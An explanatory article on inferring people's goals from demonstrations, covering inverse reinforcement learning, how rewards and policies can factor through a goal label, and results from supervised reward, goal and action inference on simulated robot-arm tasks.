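# Inferring goals from demonstrations when it is not known how the reward depends on the goal

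## Demonstrations, rewards and hidden goals

Goal inference from demonstrations is the problem of working out what a person was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The problem arises in machine learning and robotics, where a robot that has the goal, and not just the recorded movements, can pursue it from a new starting point or in a rearranged room. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states of the world, with or without the actions, produced by someone with a task in mind. Intent inference is the broader term for working out what a person wants from their behaviour, whether the answer is a goal, a reward function or a policy.

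Many methods represent each demonstration's goal with a short label. The label may be a position in space, a task number, a list of weights or a code that a neural network produces. It is useful only with a rule that turns it into a reward or behaviour, and often nobody has that rule.

### The cup task

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual formal description of a task such as using a robot arm to put a cup at a chosen spot on a table. It has a set of states $s$ (the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the cup) and a set of actions $a$ (a small movement of the gripper, a change in the gap between its fingers). The transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$, which depends only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ that assigns a number to each step, and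 a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated arm on nearly this task, with a box in place of the cup. Their reward is about as simple as a reward can be. Write $g$ for the target spot, $c(s')$ for the position of the cup after the action, and $\varepsilon$ for a tolerance:

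$$r_g(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |c(s') - g| \le \varepsilon \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So the arm collects a penalty at every step until the cup is in place.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an arm that collects ten penalties before the cup is in place has a return of about −6.5, while a slower arm that collects twenty has a return of about −8.8.

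The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Suppose the quickest route from the present state costs three more penalties. The first action on that route has a Q-value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, while an action that wastes one step has −3.44. An arm with the right Q-values therefore needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest one. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

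$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big],$$

which in words makes the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust an estimate of $Q$ until the two sides agree.

### What each kind of learning takes in and gives out

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and produces a policy, but writing the reward function is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that even putting a peg in a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward, and that most real tasks need far more complex ones. People can walk and drive easily, but few could write a reward function for either.

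Imitation learning does not use the reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. This produces only a policy, which does not separate what mattered to the demonstrator from what did not. If the demonstrator moved the cup around a plate that has since been removed, the policy may still move the cup around the empty space.

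Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. It also needs a behaviour model, which is the assumed rule by which a demonstrator with a given reward chooses actions, and usually the rest of the MDP. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then optimise the inferred reward. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, give a reason to do this even though inferring a policy directly takes fewer steps. If the dynamics of the environment change, engineers can train a new policy on the old reward, whereas an inferred policy stays wrong until somebody collects new data. However, IRL is ambiguous because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

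Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning starts from a set of goals, each with a reward $r_g$, instead of demonstrations. It learns one policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, and often one Q-function $Q(s,a,g)$, with the goal as an extra input, so a single network works for every spot on the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues used this in a method they call hindsight replay. When the arm aims at one spot and the box ends up at another, the algorithm stores the episode a second time, with the rewards recomputed as if the box's actual landing place had been the target. On a toy problem, flipping $n$ bits until they match a target string, a standard algorithm could solve at most 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it could solve up to 50. The algorithm can recompute the rewards because the programmers supplied the formula for $r_g$ beforehand, for every $g$.

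### The maximum-entropy demonstrator

A behaviour model that requires perfect behaviour is of little use with people. One fumble would have probability zero, and no sensible reward could account for the recording. The usual remedy is the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Let $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ be a trajectory with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and let $z$ be the goal latent, an unobserved variable attached to the demonstration that is meant to say which task the demonstrator had in mind. Then

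$$p(\tau \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z_z}\,\Big[\,p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\,\exp\Big(\sum_{t} r_z(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that the bracket is the probability of the trajectory according to the dynamics alone. It is zero for a trajectory in which the cup passes through the table top. The exponential represents the demonstrator's choice, and each extra unit of total reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The constant $Z_z$, called the partition function, is the bracket times the exponential, summed over all trajectories. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

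Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the arm has just three routes to the spot, with total rewards of −5, −6 and −10. The model gives them probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, so clumsier routes are less likely but still possible. The model's name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that agrees with the data and leaves the most uncertainty about everything else.

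$Z_z$ differs from goal to goal. It is large when the goal's reward is easy to collect, for instance when the target is right beside the cup and many trajectories reach it with little effort. It is small for a spot behind a row of bottles. Inferring which of two spots a demonstrator had in mind requires accounting for this difference by computing or approximating $Z_z$. In large or continuous domains, this computation is the main computational difficulty, according to *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016).

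The formula also has a flaw when outcomes depend on chance: it models the demonstrator as though they could choose to be lucky. Suppose the demonstrator can either carry the cup, for a total reward of −10, or shove it across the table. One shove in ten lands the cup on the spot, for a total of −1, and the other nine smash it, for −100. The shove is worth −90.1 on average, so a sensible person carries the cup. Yet the formula makes the lucky shove about 800 times as probable as carrying the cup, because the one-in-ten chance only divides its relative probability by ten, while the higher reward multiplies it by $e^9$.

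The version that Gleave and Toyer recommend for such settings, maximum causal entropy, applies the exponential to single actions and averages over what may happen next:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \quad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \quad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Here the shove has a Q-value of −90.1 and the carry has one of −10, so the shove almost never happens. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the two versions are the same and $Z_z = e^{V(s_0)}$.

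### Many people, many goals

The discussion so far has assumed that every demonstrator wants the same thing. Traditional IRL likewise assumes a single reward that does not change, as Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. Work on learning from a few examples often makes the same assumption. For example, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) assumes that all the demonstrations in its training set convey one shared intent.

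Suppose a dataset contains a few thousand recordings of people putting cups on tables. Some wanted the cup by the sink, some by the window and some within a child's reach, but nobody recorded which. Pooling these recordings causes problems. Levine gives a one-dimensional example in which the actions −1 and +1 both earn a high reward and 0 earns a low one. A policy with a single peak, fitted to the good actions by regression, settles on 0, the worst choice available. The equivalent for cups is a spot halfway between the sink and the window. Pooled IRL does a little better because it can find a reward that is high for either spot, but a robot that optimises this reward will use whichever spot is nearer, regardless of who asked.

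The natural fix is to give each demonstration its own $z$. The algorithm in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups whole trajectories by similarity of behaviour, so each demonstration has a single goal, and then learns a reward for each group. The review *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes an imitation counterpart, in which the policy takes a latent intention as an extra input and each value of the intention selects a different skill. This method separates the skills while it learns a policy for them, so it does not need recordings already divided by task. Sheng and colleagues let the goal switch partway through a demonstration, which seems right for a person who fetches a cup and then remembers that they also need a saucer.

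Suppose one of these methods has sorted the recordings and labels a new one "spot 7". If 7 is an entry in a list of coordinates, the robot can put those coordinates into the formula for $r_g$ and get a reward it can optimise from any starting position. It could also use a policy that engineers have already trained to take spot numbers as input. But if 7 is an arbitrary number that a clustering algorithm gave to a group of similar recordings, the robot knows only that this person wanted the same thing as the people in those recordings, which is not enough for it to act on.

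*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, formally defines a goal as a triple: a vector that a policy can take as input, a reward function, and a function that sets the timescale for reaching the goal. Besides the vector, a learner needs either a function $h$, shared by all tasks, such that $h(s,a,z)$ is the reward for the task with label $z$, or a shared policy that is optimal when given $z$. When either exists, the reward or the policy factors through the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues define goal inference so that its target must determine the reward or an optimal policy. They add that a person who labels behaviour with goals must already know such a factorisation, which they consider unrealistic for many real-world tasks.

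This affects whether machines do what people intend. Intent inference is already used in robotic assistance, brain-computer interfaces and the forecasting of human movement, where systems act on what they infer about a person. If the label is right but the rule for decoding it is wrong, the system will competently pursue the wrong thing. Even the plain cup reward has this problem, since it depends on the cup's position but not on whether the coffee is still in it. Such errors can be hard to foresee. Schwarzer and colleagues trained simulated arms on rewards that a model had inferred from demonstrations. At one stage the model fitted the large reward for success well but the small rewards for grasping poorly, and the arms often failed to pick up the object at all.

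The difficulty of the problem depends on what the learner is given. In the easiest case, goal labels are available. Somebody has recorded where the cup was meant to go in a large set of past demonstrations, and a model can learn from these records to predict the spot for a new demonstration. In another case, the labels are missing but the reward formula $r_g$ is known for every goal $g$, here every spot on the table, and the learner has to find the spot that best explains the movements.

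With less information, the learner may know only that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as the tilt of the cup, its height above the table and its distance from a laptop. The weights differ from person to person, and the list of weights is the goal. In the last case, the learner has only the demonstrations, which contain neither goal labels nor the function that relates those labels to the reward, and it must infer both at the same time.

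## What it means for a reward or a policy to factor through a goal

The cup tasks differ only in what each person wants. The table, the arm and the effect of each movement are the same for everyone. Formally, the tasks are MDPs that differ only in the reward function, $r_i$ for task $i$.

The rewards factor through a goal if each task has a label $z_i$ and a single function $h$ gives every task's reward from its label:

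$$r_i(s,a) = h(s,a,z_i) \quad \text{for every task } i,\ \text{state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

This is a reward factorisation. In a policy factorisation, a single policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ is optimal for each task $i$ when given $z_i$.

Schwarzer and colleagues relied on a policy factorisation when they tested goal inference on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their label was the target's three coordinates, which Meta-World's expert policies turned into movements. To fit a reward, they first had to add the starting positions of the gripper and the object to the state, because Meta-World's rewards depend partly on those positions and the default state omits them. Whether a reward factors through a goal can therefore depend on what the designers include in the state $s$.

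### Why every set of tasks factors

Taken literally, both definitions hold for any set of tasks. For rewards, let $z_i$ be the task's index $i$, and let $h$ be a table that lists the reward of every task in every state. Alternatively, let $z_i$ be the entire reward function, and let $h$ evaluate it, so that $h(s,a,r) = r(s,a)$. For policies, we can solve every task in advance, store the solutions, and use $z$ to select one.

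In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a system first trains without the rewards it will face and must then act well as soon as it is given one. Ollivier (2025) points out in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that this problem is easy without limits on computation, because the system could work out the optimal policy for every possible reward beforehand. But if the state space is continuous, a label that contains the whole reward function has infinitely many entries.

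Any reward can also be made linear trivially. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) assume in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward is a weighted sum of features, and they call this "not restrictive" because one of the features could be the reward itself. This works for any single reward, but representing a thousand unrelated rewards this way requires a thousand features.

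To be useful, a factorisation must therefore also have a label compact enough for a learner to infer from a few demonstrations. Somebody must know $h$, or a learner must be able to find it from the available data. Both conditions must also hold for goals that were not in the training set.

The number of entries in $z$ does not show whether these conditions hold. If $z$ is a task number, it has only one entry, but $h$ is a table with one row per task and has no row for a new task. If $z$ is a pair of coordinates, the distance formula for the cup works for any spot, including new ones.

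Making $z$ too small is also a problem, because tasks with different rewards then get the same label. Ollivier proves that the best policy for such a label is the optimal policy for the average of the rewards that share it, weighted by how common they are. Suppose seven people in ten want the cup by the sink, three want it by the window, and all ten have the same label. Each person's reward is 0 for the right spot and −1 everywhere else, so the average reward is −0.3 by the sink, −0.7 by the window and −1 elsewhere. A robot that optimises this average will usually take the cup to the sink, and three people in ten will get the wrong spot.

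According to Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the designer of a label has to balance keeping everything that matters about the reward with making the label vary smoothly enough for a policy trained on some labels to work on others.

### Common forms of the label

| Form of $z$ | What $h(s,a,z)$ is | Entries in $z$ |
|---|---|---|
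| Goal state | 0 if the next state equals $z$, −1 otherwise | As many as the state has |
| Target position | 0 if the object ends up within $\varepsilon$ of $z$, −1 otherwise | Two or three |
| Weights on reward features | The weighted sum $z^\top \phi(s,a)$ | One per feature |
| One-hot index (a 1 in the task's place, 0 elsewhere) | The stored reward of that task at $(s,a)$ | One per task |
| Parameters of a reward network | The network's output for $(s,a)$ | Hundreds to millions |

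A goal state fixes every detail, including ones the person may not care about, such as the angle of the robot's elbow, while a target position fixes only the part that matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a point moving in a plane to reach a given $x$-coordinate. Here $z$ is one number, although the state has two. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ matters because, in a continuous space, a policy with some randomness usually has no chance of hitting one exact state. Ollivier notes that if the reward is 1 at that state and 0 everywhere else, every Q-value is zero and there is nothing to learn from.

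When the label is a vector of weights on features $\phi$, it can be very compact or not compact at all, depending on the features. Barreto and colleagues describe a business that makes the same goods on the same production line while prices keep changing. The features are the quantities of each good, the weights are the prices, and a new price list is a new task. By contrast, *Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example with one feature per grid cell, equal to 1 when the agent is in that cell, so each weight is the reward for entering one cell. This is the trivial factorisation again, because the weight vector is the full reward model "written out as a vector" (*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

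Researchers who adapt language models to individual users also use the term "reward factorisation" for the linear kind. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the model's response, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of features that all users share. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 questions about which of two responses the user prefers. Training a separate reward model for each user would typically require thousands of data points.

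Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that such a factorisation is never unique. Multiplying the feature vector by any invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every reward unchanged. A weight of 0.8 therefore has no meaning without the feature it belongs to. Some methods restrict the weights further. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) requires a user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so a user who dislikes formal responses has no suitable weights unless one of the features rewards informality.

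A one-hot index encodes only the task number. Any two one-hot labels are equally far apart, so the distances between them don't reflect that a spot by the sink is more like a neighbouring spot than like one by the window.

Using a network's parameters as the label is the opposite extreme. $h$ is known, because anyone can run the network, and the network can represent almost any reward. But even a small network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and one output has 769 parameters. Reordering the hidden units also leaves the reward unchanged, so a vast number of labels describe the same task, and the average of two of them may describe a different task. The parameters are therefore a poor target for a model that predicts labels by minimising squared error.

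Di Ventura and colleagues describe functional reward encoding, which learns a shorter label. One network takes a sample of states with their rewards and compresses it into $z$, and a decoder trained alongside it serves as $h$. The training rewards are a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and the outputs of random networks. How well the label works for a new task depends on whether its reward resembles those in the mixture.

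### A worked example with linear rewards

Suppose the cup can be in one of four places, and four people assign the following rewards to them.

| Task | Sink | Window | Child's reach | Tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three tasks, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and neither A nor B is a multiple of the other, so the rows have rank 2 and two features are enough. The first feature can be A's reward and the second B's. The feature vector is then (1,0) at the sink, (0,1) at the window, (0,0) within the child's reach and (1,1) on the tray. The labels are (1,0) for A, (0,1) for B and (1,1) for C. The dot product of C's label and the tray's feature vector is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, which is C's reward for the tray.

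Barreto and colleagues observe that a reward never needs more features than it has transitions with non-zero reward. The limit here is three, because A, B and C reward only the sink, the window and the tray. The rank is below three because the tray's reward is always the sum of the other two.

Now add task D. Every label $(w_1, w_2)$ produces the rewards $(w_1,\ w_2,\ 0,\ w_1+w_2)$, so no label can reward a cup within the child's reach. The usual remedy is the label with the smallest squared error, which is

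$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 1 + (w_1+w_2)^2.$$

This is smallest when both weights are zero, because D's reward is orthogonal to both features. The best approximation to D's reward is therefore zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including one that never moves the cup.

Zero reward is easy to notice, but other mistakes look like ordinary preferences and can't be detected from the label alone. Suppose a fifth person likes the sink and the child's reach equally, with rewards (1,0,1,0). The best label is now (2/3, −1/3), which produces the rewards (2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3). According to this label, the person dislikes the window and somewhat likes the tray, though they care about neither.

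The linear form can also need many features for tasks that are simple to describe. Suppose there are $N$ places and $N$ tasks, each of which rewards having the cup at a different place. The table of rewards has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is $N$ and the tasks need $N$ linear features. With 1,000 places and 100 features, even the best features leave 90% of the total squared reward unexplained. If $h$ may be non-linear, one number is enough. Let $z$ be the number of the place, and let $h$ be 1 when the cup is there and 0 otherwise. Unlike a table of task numbers, this rule also covers places added later.

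A non-linear formula does not always mean many linear features. Andrychowicz and colleagues also consider a reward equal to minus the squared distance from the goal. If the cup is at $(x,y)$ and the target is at $(g_x,g_y)$, this expands to

$$-(x^2+y^2) + 2g_x x + 2g_y y - (g_x^2+g_y^2),$$

which is a weighted sum of just four features: $x^2+y^2$, $x$, $y$ and the constant 1. Four weights therefore cover every spot on the table. But the choice of reward also affects learning. In their robot-arm experiments, hindsight replay worked better with the plain success-or-failure reward than with rewards based on distance.

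A weighted sum of features can also fail to represent a preference for a middle value. Suppose someone likes a cup about half full. If the only feature is how full the cup is, a weighted sum can favor only fuller cups or emptier ones. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives a bell-shaped reward around a preferred value as a case where a linear fit may have a large error. Adding the square of the fullness as a second feature would allow a peak at a middle value, but the designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

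### From rewards to policies

If the dynamics are fixed, a reward factorisation always gives a policy factorisation. The label determines the reward through $h$, and the reward determines the optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a,z)$, through the Bellman equation. The shared policy takes the action with the highest $Q^*(s,a,z)$, with a fixed rule for ties. This proves that the policy exists, but computing it still requires either solving the task again for each new $z$ or training one goal-conditioned network for all of them. Successor features and forward-backward representations, discussed again under linear goals, reduce that computation.

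The converse is false, because a policy factorisation can discard most of the information in the reward. With four states and two actions, there are only 2⁴ = 16 policies that choose one action per state, and for any reward at least one of them is optimal. A label with 16 possible values is therefore enough to identify an optimal policy for every reward in that environment, even though there are infinitely many rewards.

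The label can omit information about the reward that matters when the dynamics change. Suppose a simple arm has three actions: the first puts a cup by the sink, the second by the window and the third on the tray. Mira's rewards for these places are 3, 1 and 2, and Tom's are 3, 2 and 1. Both want the cup by the sink, so the label "first action" gives each of them an optimal policy. If a drying rack then blocks the place by the sink, the first action leaves the cup where it was, for a reward of 0. Mira would now choose the tray and Tom the window. Because they have the same label, no policy computed from the label alone can be optimal for both.

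One can construct a reward from the policy by giving 1 for whichever action the policy chooses and 0 for the others. The policy is optimal for this reward, but the reward is neither Mira's nor Tom's, and it still favours the first action when the drying rack is in place. IRL remains ambiguous even when the dynamics stay fixed.

A target position can be an input to a policy or part of a reward formula. The Meta-World coordinates were inputs to existing policies, but in a reward formula they would remain useful after the dynamics changed, as long as the formula referred to the outcome, such as where the cup ends up. A reward $r(s,a)$ that averages over possible outcomes already includes the old transition probabilities, so it can also become outdated when the dynamics change.

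### Other factorisations with similar names

A factored state space describes the state as a list of variables, such as the position of the cup, the position of the plate and the gap between the gripper's fingers. The transition probabilities then split into a product, with each variable depending on only a few others. This can greatly reduce the computation needed for planning, but it is a property of the environment and applies even when there is only one task. The reward in such a model is often a sum of terms, each involving a few variables. This resembles a weighted sum of features, but it is a reward factorisation only if many tasks share the same terms and the weights vary between tasks.

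Another relative is the universal value function approximator, a network that estimates the value of any state for any goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, introduced it and compared two designs. The more direct one feeds the state and the goal into a single network. The other has one network that turns the state into a short vector $\phi(s)$ and another that turns the goal into a vector $\psi(g)$, and it estimates the value as

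$$V(s,g) \approx \phi(s)^\top \psi(g).$$

To train the second design, Schaul and colleagues arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They factorised the table to get a short vector for each row and column, then trained the two networks to predict those vectors. On a small grid world with two rooms and deadly lava, this was about ten times faster than training everything at once. In a world with four rooms, the policies were already optimal at a low rank (the length of the vectors), although the value errors kept shrinking as the rank increased. A network trained only on goals in three of the rooms could also reach goals in the fourth.

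With either design, if the network estimates $Q(s,a,g)$ accurately, taking the action with the highest value gives a policy factorisation. The dot product is an additional assumption about the values. Schaul and colleagues chose the reward formula for these experiments in advance, and it usually gave a reward of 1 for entering the goal state.

Values can be close to low rank when rewards are not. Suppose there are 50 places in a ring, each the goal of one task, and the cup moves at random to a neighbouring place at every step. If $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities and $R$ is the table of rewards, the table of values is $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R$, which has rank 50, like $R$. But neighbouring places have similar values, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the best rank-7 approximation captures about 78% of the sum of squared entries in the value table, compared with 14% for the reward table.

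Low rank still limits which relationships between states and goals a model can represent. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) argues that a dot product between a vector for the state and action and a vector for the goal can capture only linear ones. It proposes a network in which the goal's vector also depends on the current state.

The last of these notions concerns the successor measure, which is the expected number of future visits to each state under a policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted. With finitely many states, it is the matrix $M^\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $P_\pi$ contains the transition probabilities under $\pi$. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) uses the same matrix to turn features of single states into discounted sums of features.

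Suppose a policy moves the cup from the sink to the window in one step and leaves it there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the row of $M^\pi$ for a cup that starts at the sink has entries 1 for the sink and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for the window. A person who gets a reward of 1 for each step the cup spends by the window values this policy at 9, while a person who gets the same reward for the sink values it at 1. Both values come from the same row. Forward-backward representations approximate such matrices by products of smaller ones. This factorisation compresses information about where policies lead, but someone must still supply a reward, or a label with a known $h$, to choose between policies.

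## Predicting goals from labelled examples

Suppose that, for each of several hundred past requests, a café has recordings of somebody showing a robot where to put a cup, along with the spot the person meant. A model can learn to predict the spot from the recordings, so nobody has to specify how people demonstrate. If the café's customers always point a little to the left of the spot they mean, the model learns to correct for it.

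Schwarzer and colleagues (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026) treat behaviour as an indication of what a person wants, even if it is a poor way to get it. A wave towards a shelf is therefore a usable demonstration, although waving does not move the cup the person wants moved. Standard IRL would look for a reward that makes waving a good plan.

### Goals, rewards and actions as labels

The training data consist of many tasks. Each task has a set $T$ of recordings, which contain observations but no actions, and labels of one of three kinds. In supervised goal inference, the label is a goal vector $z$. In supervised reward inference, it is the reward $r(s)$ at each of a number of sampled states, and in supervised action inference it is the best action $\pi(s)$ at each sampled state. All three methods minimise an average squared error:

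$$\text{goal: } \|f(T)-z\|^2 \qquad \text{reward: } \big(g(s,f(T))-r(s)\big)^2 \qquad \text{action: } \|g(s,f(T))-\pi(s)\|^2$$

The network $f$ encodes the recordings. In goal inference, it outputs the predicted goal. In the other two methods, it outputs a code for the task, which a second network $g$ combines with a state to predict the reward or action there. In reward inference, $g$ serves as the shared function $h$, and training finds both $h$ and the labels that go with it. The sampled states need not come from the recordings. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend choosing them to represent the states a robot will pass through while it learns the task.

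The encoder $f$ first uses a transformer, a network for processing sequences, to turn each recording into 100 numbers. A set transformer, which ignores the order of its inputs, then combines the encoded recordings into one task code of 256 numbers, or three numbers for goal inference. The encoder takes the most computation, but it runs only once per task. Computing the reward at a new state requires only a pass through a few small layers.

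Replacing the set transformer with a plain sum made reward and action inference slightly worse when there were many demonstrations, and made goal inference exceptionally poor with 100 demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble controlling the size of the large sum. This problem matters more for goal inference because its output must be a set of coordinates.

### Tests with misleading demonstrations

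The main experiments used two Meta-World tasks. In the reach task, the robot must move its hand to a target position. In the pick-and-place task, it must grasp an object and carry it there. There were 30 trials, each with a new dataset. Unless an experiment varied the amount of data, a dataset had 1,280 tasks, and reward inference used 10,000 labelled states per task. A scripted controller that only moved the hand produced every demonstration, so even the pick-and-place demonstrations never showed the robot grasping an object.

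The controller demonstrated badly in several ways:

- **Noisy:** at every step, with probability $\varepsilon$, the hand heads for a random location instead of the target.
- **Displaced:** the hand goes directly to the wrong place. If $o$ is a fixed central point and $g$ the true target, it goes to $o + \alpha(g-o)$ in the horizontal plane. With $\alpha = -1$, this is the mirror image of the target.
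- **Circling:** the hand draws a circle around the mirror image of the target. The arm cannot always reach the far side of the circle, so averaging the hand's positions does not give the centre.
- **Gesture:** the hand starts at a random point above the table and moves towards the target for 50 steps.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the robot's average distance from the target over the whole episode to its starting distance. Even an excellent policy scores below 1 because the robot needs time to reach the target. A robot that does nothing scores 0, and a negative score means that the robot moved away from the target.

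On pick-and-place from gestures, reward inference scored 0.822, goal inference 0.790 and action inference 0.791. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.903. Behaviour cloning and two adversarial imitation methods all scored about zero, as expected, since they copy a hand waving above an object. They also had no labelled tasks to learn from, so their scores show that copying fails here, but not which method makes better use of the same data.

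Reward inference's lead over goal inference is smaller than reward inference's standard error of 0.051. Goal inference had a standard error of only 0.002. Over 30 trials, a standard error of 0.051 implies a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is very large for scores that rarely exceed 0.9. Three complete failures among 30 otherwise excellent runs would produce almost exactly this average and standard error. The individual scores may have had a different pattern, but some runs must have gone badly wrong.

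Displacing the demonstrations barely reduced performance, since the displacement is the same in every task and the model only has to learn to undo it. For example, a hand that always goes to the mirror image of the target shows where the target is as clearly as one that goes to the target. Noise, unlike displacement, destroys information. Reward inference still did better than the imitation methods when given a single demonstration in which the hand headed for a random location 87% of the time, and it improved with more demonstrations.

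### What the expert policy contributes

The difference between goals and rewards as labels is clearest when there are few training tasks. These are the scores for pick-and-place from circling demonstrations, where training on the true reward again scored 0.903:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Goal inference | Action inference | Reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.018 |
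| 80 | 1,000 | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.269 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.764 | 0.744 | 0.502 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.221 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.757 | 0.773 | 0.768 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.708 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.614 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.795 | 0.715 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.765 | 0.795 | 0.784 |

Goal inference uses no labelled states, so its score does not depend on how many there are. With 80 tasks, its labels were 80 target positions, or 240 numbers. Reward inference had up to 800,000 labelled states for the same tasks and still scored much lower. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the dip from 0.768 to 0.708 at 320 tasks to the network's limited size. They found that larger models' scores rose steadily with more data.

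Goal inference did so well because Meta-World's expert policy could already do the hardest part of the task, which is to find the object, grasp it and carry it to a given position. The policy factorisation was already provided, so the model only had to predict that position. The same expert also provided the action labels for action inference. Reward inference required learning a reward precise enough to teach a new policy how to grasp, then training that policy with reinforcement learning for ten million steps.

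Two other results support this explanation. On the reach task with circling demonstrations and 1,280 tasks, goal inference scored 0.972, while reinforcement learning on the true reward scored 0.957. Predicting a target cannot be better than knowing the reward, so the advantage must come from the expert policy. On pick-and-place, goal inference barely improved when the number of tasks rose from 80 to 1,280. The expert probably limited performance there too, because Schwarzer and colleagues had slowed it down to stop it from dropping the object. A policy trained on the true reward did better than the expert, and one trained on an inferred reward can too.

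The experiments therefore show that a model can infer a target from very misleading behaviour, but not that goal labels are enough when there is no expert policy. This could be tested by putting the predicted target into the reward formula and training a policy on the result, as reward inference does with its own output. The test would separate the benefit of an easy label from the benefit of already having an expert policy.

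Schwarzer and colleagues don't recommend goal inference for general use, despite its scores, partly because the people who label goals rarely know a factorisation. The label is obvious if a cup has to go on a spot, but if a kitchen has to be tidy, it is hard to choose the numbers for the label and harder to write a policy that accepts them. Action labels have a similar problem, because the labeller has to know the best movement of the robot's joints in every state. A policy trained to reproduce those labels also cannot become better than the labeller.

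### What reward labels require

A person can rate how good a situation is without knowing any formula, and Schwarzer and colleagues expect such labels to be easier to collect in many real situations. They did not test this with people. In their experiments, the labels came from Meta-World's reward formula, which uses the target position. A factorisation therefore produced the training data, although the model did not have access to it. For tasks without a formula, they suggest that people could label rewards or preferences, or software could estimate rewards from speech or facial expressions.

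The amount of labelling could be a serious obstacle. On the reach task with circling demonstrations, 8,000 labelled states (80 tasks with 100 states each) gave a score of 0.495. At five seconds per label, labelling them would take about 11 hours. The pick-and-place score of 0.768 required 320,000 labels, which would take about 440 hours, or 11 working weeks. Schwarzer and colleagues hope that models pretrained on unlabelled data will reduce the number needed.

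The labelled states also have to cover every region the policy may visit. If a region is missing, the model's reward predictions there are unreliable, and some will be too high. Reinforcement learning is very good at finding those errors. A model can be accurate on 99% of states and still produce a useless policy if the other 1% includes a corner of the table where it wrongly predicts a high reward. Schwarzer and colleagues observed this exploitation, called reward hacking, and found it a particular problem in pick-and-place.

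One cause was the same lack of network capacity that made the arms fail to grasp the object. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore raised the share of pick-and-place states in the training data from 5% to 20% during training, so that the small rewards for approaching and grasping would count for more. Small errors do less damage in goal and action inference, because neither involves searching for high predicted rewards. They trained the models for both for 500 passes through the data instead of 2,000 and found the loss of precision insignificant.

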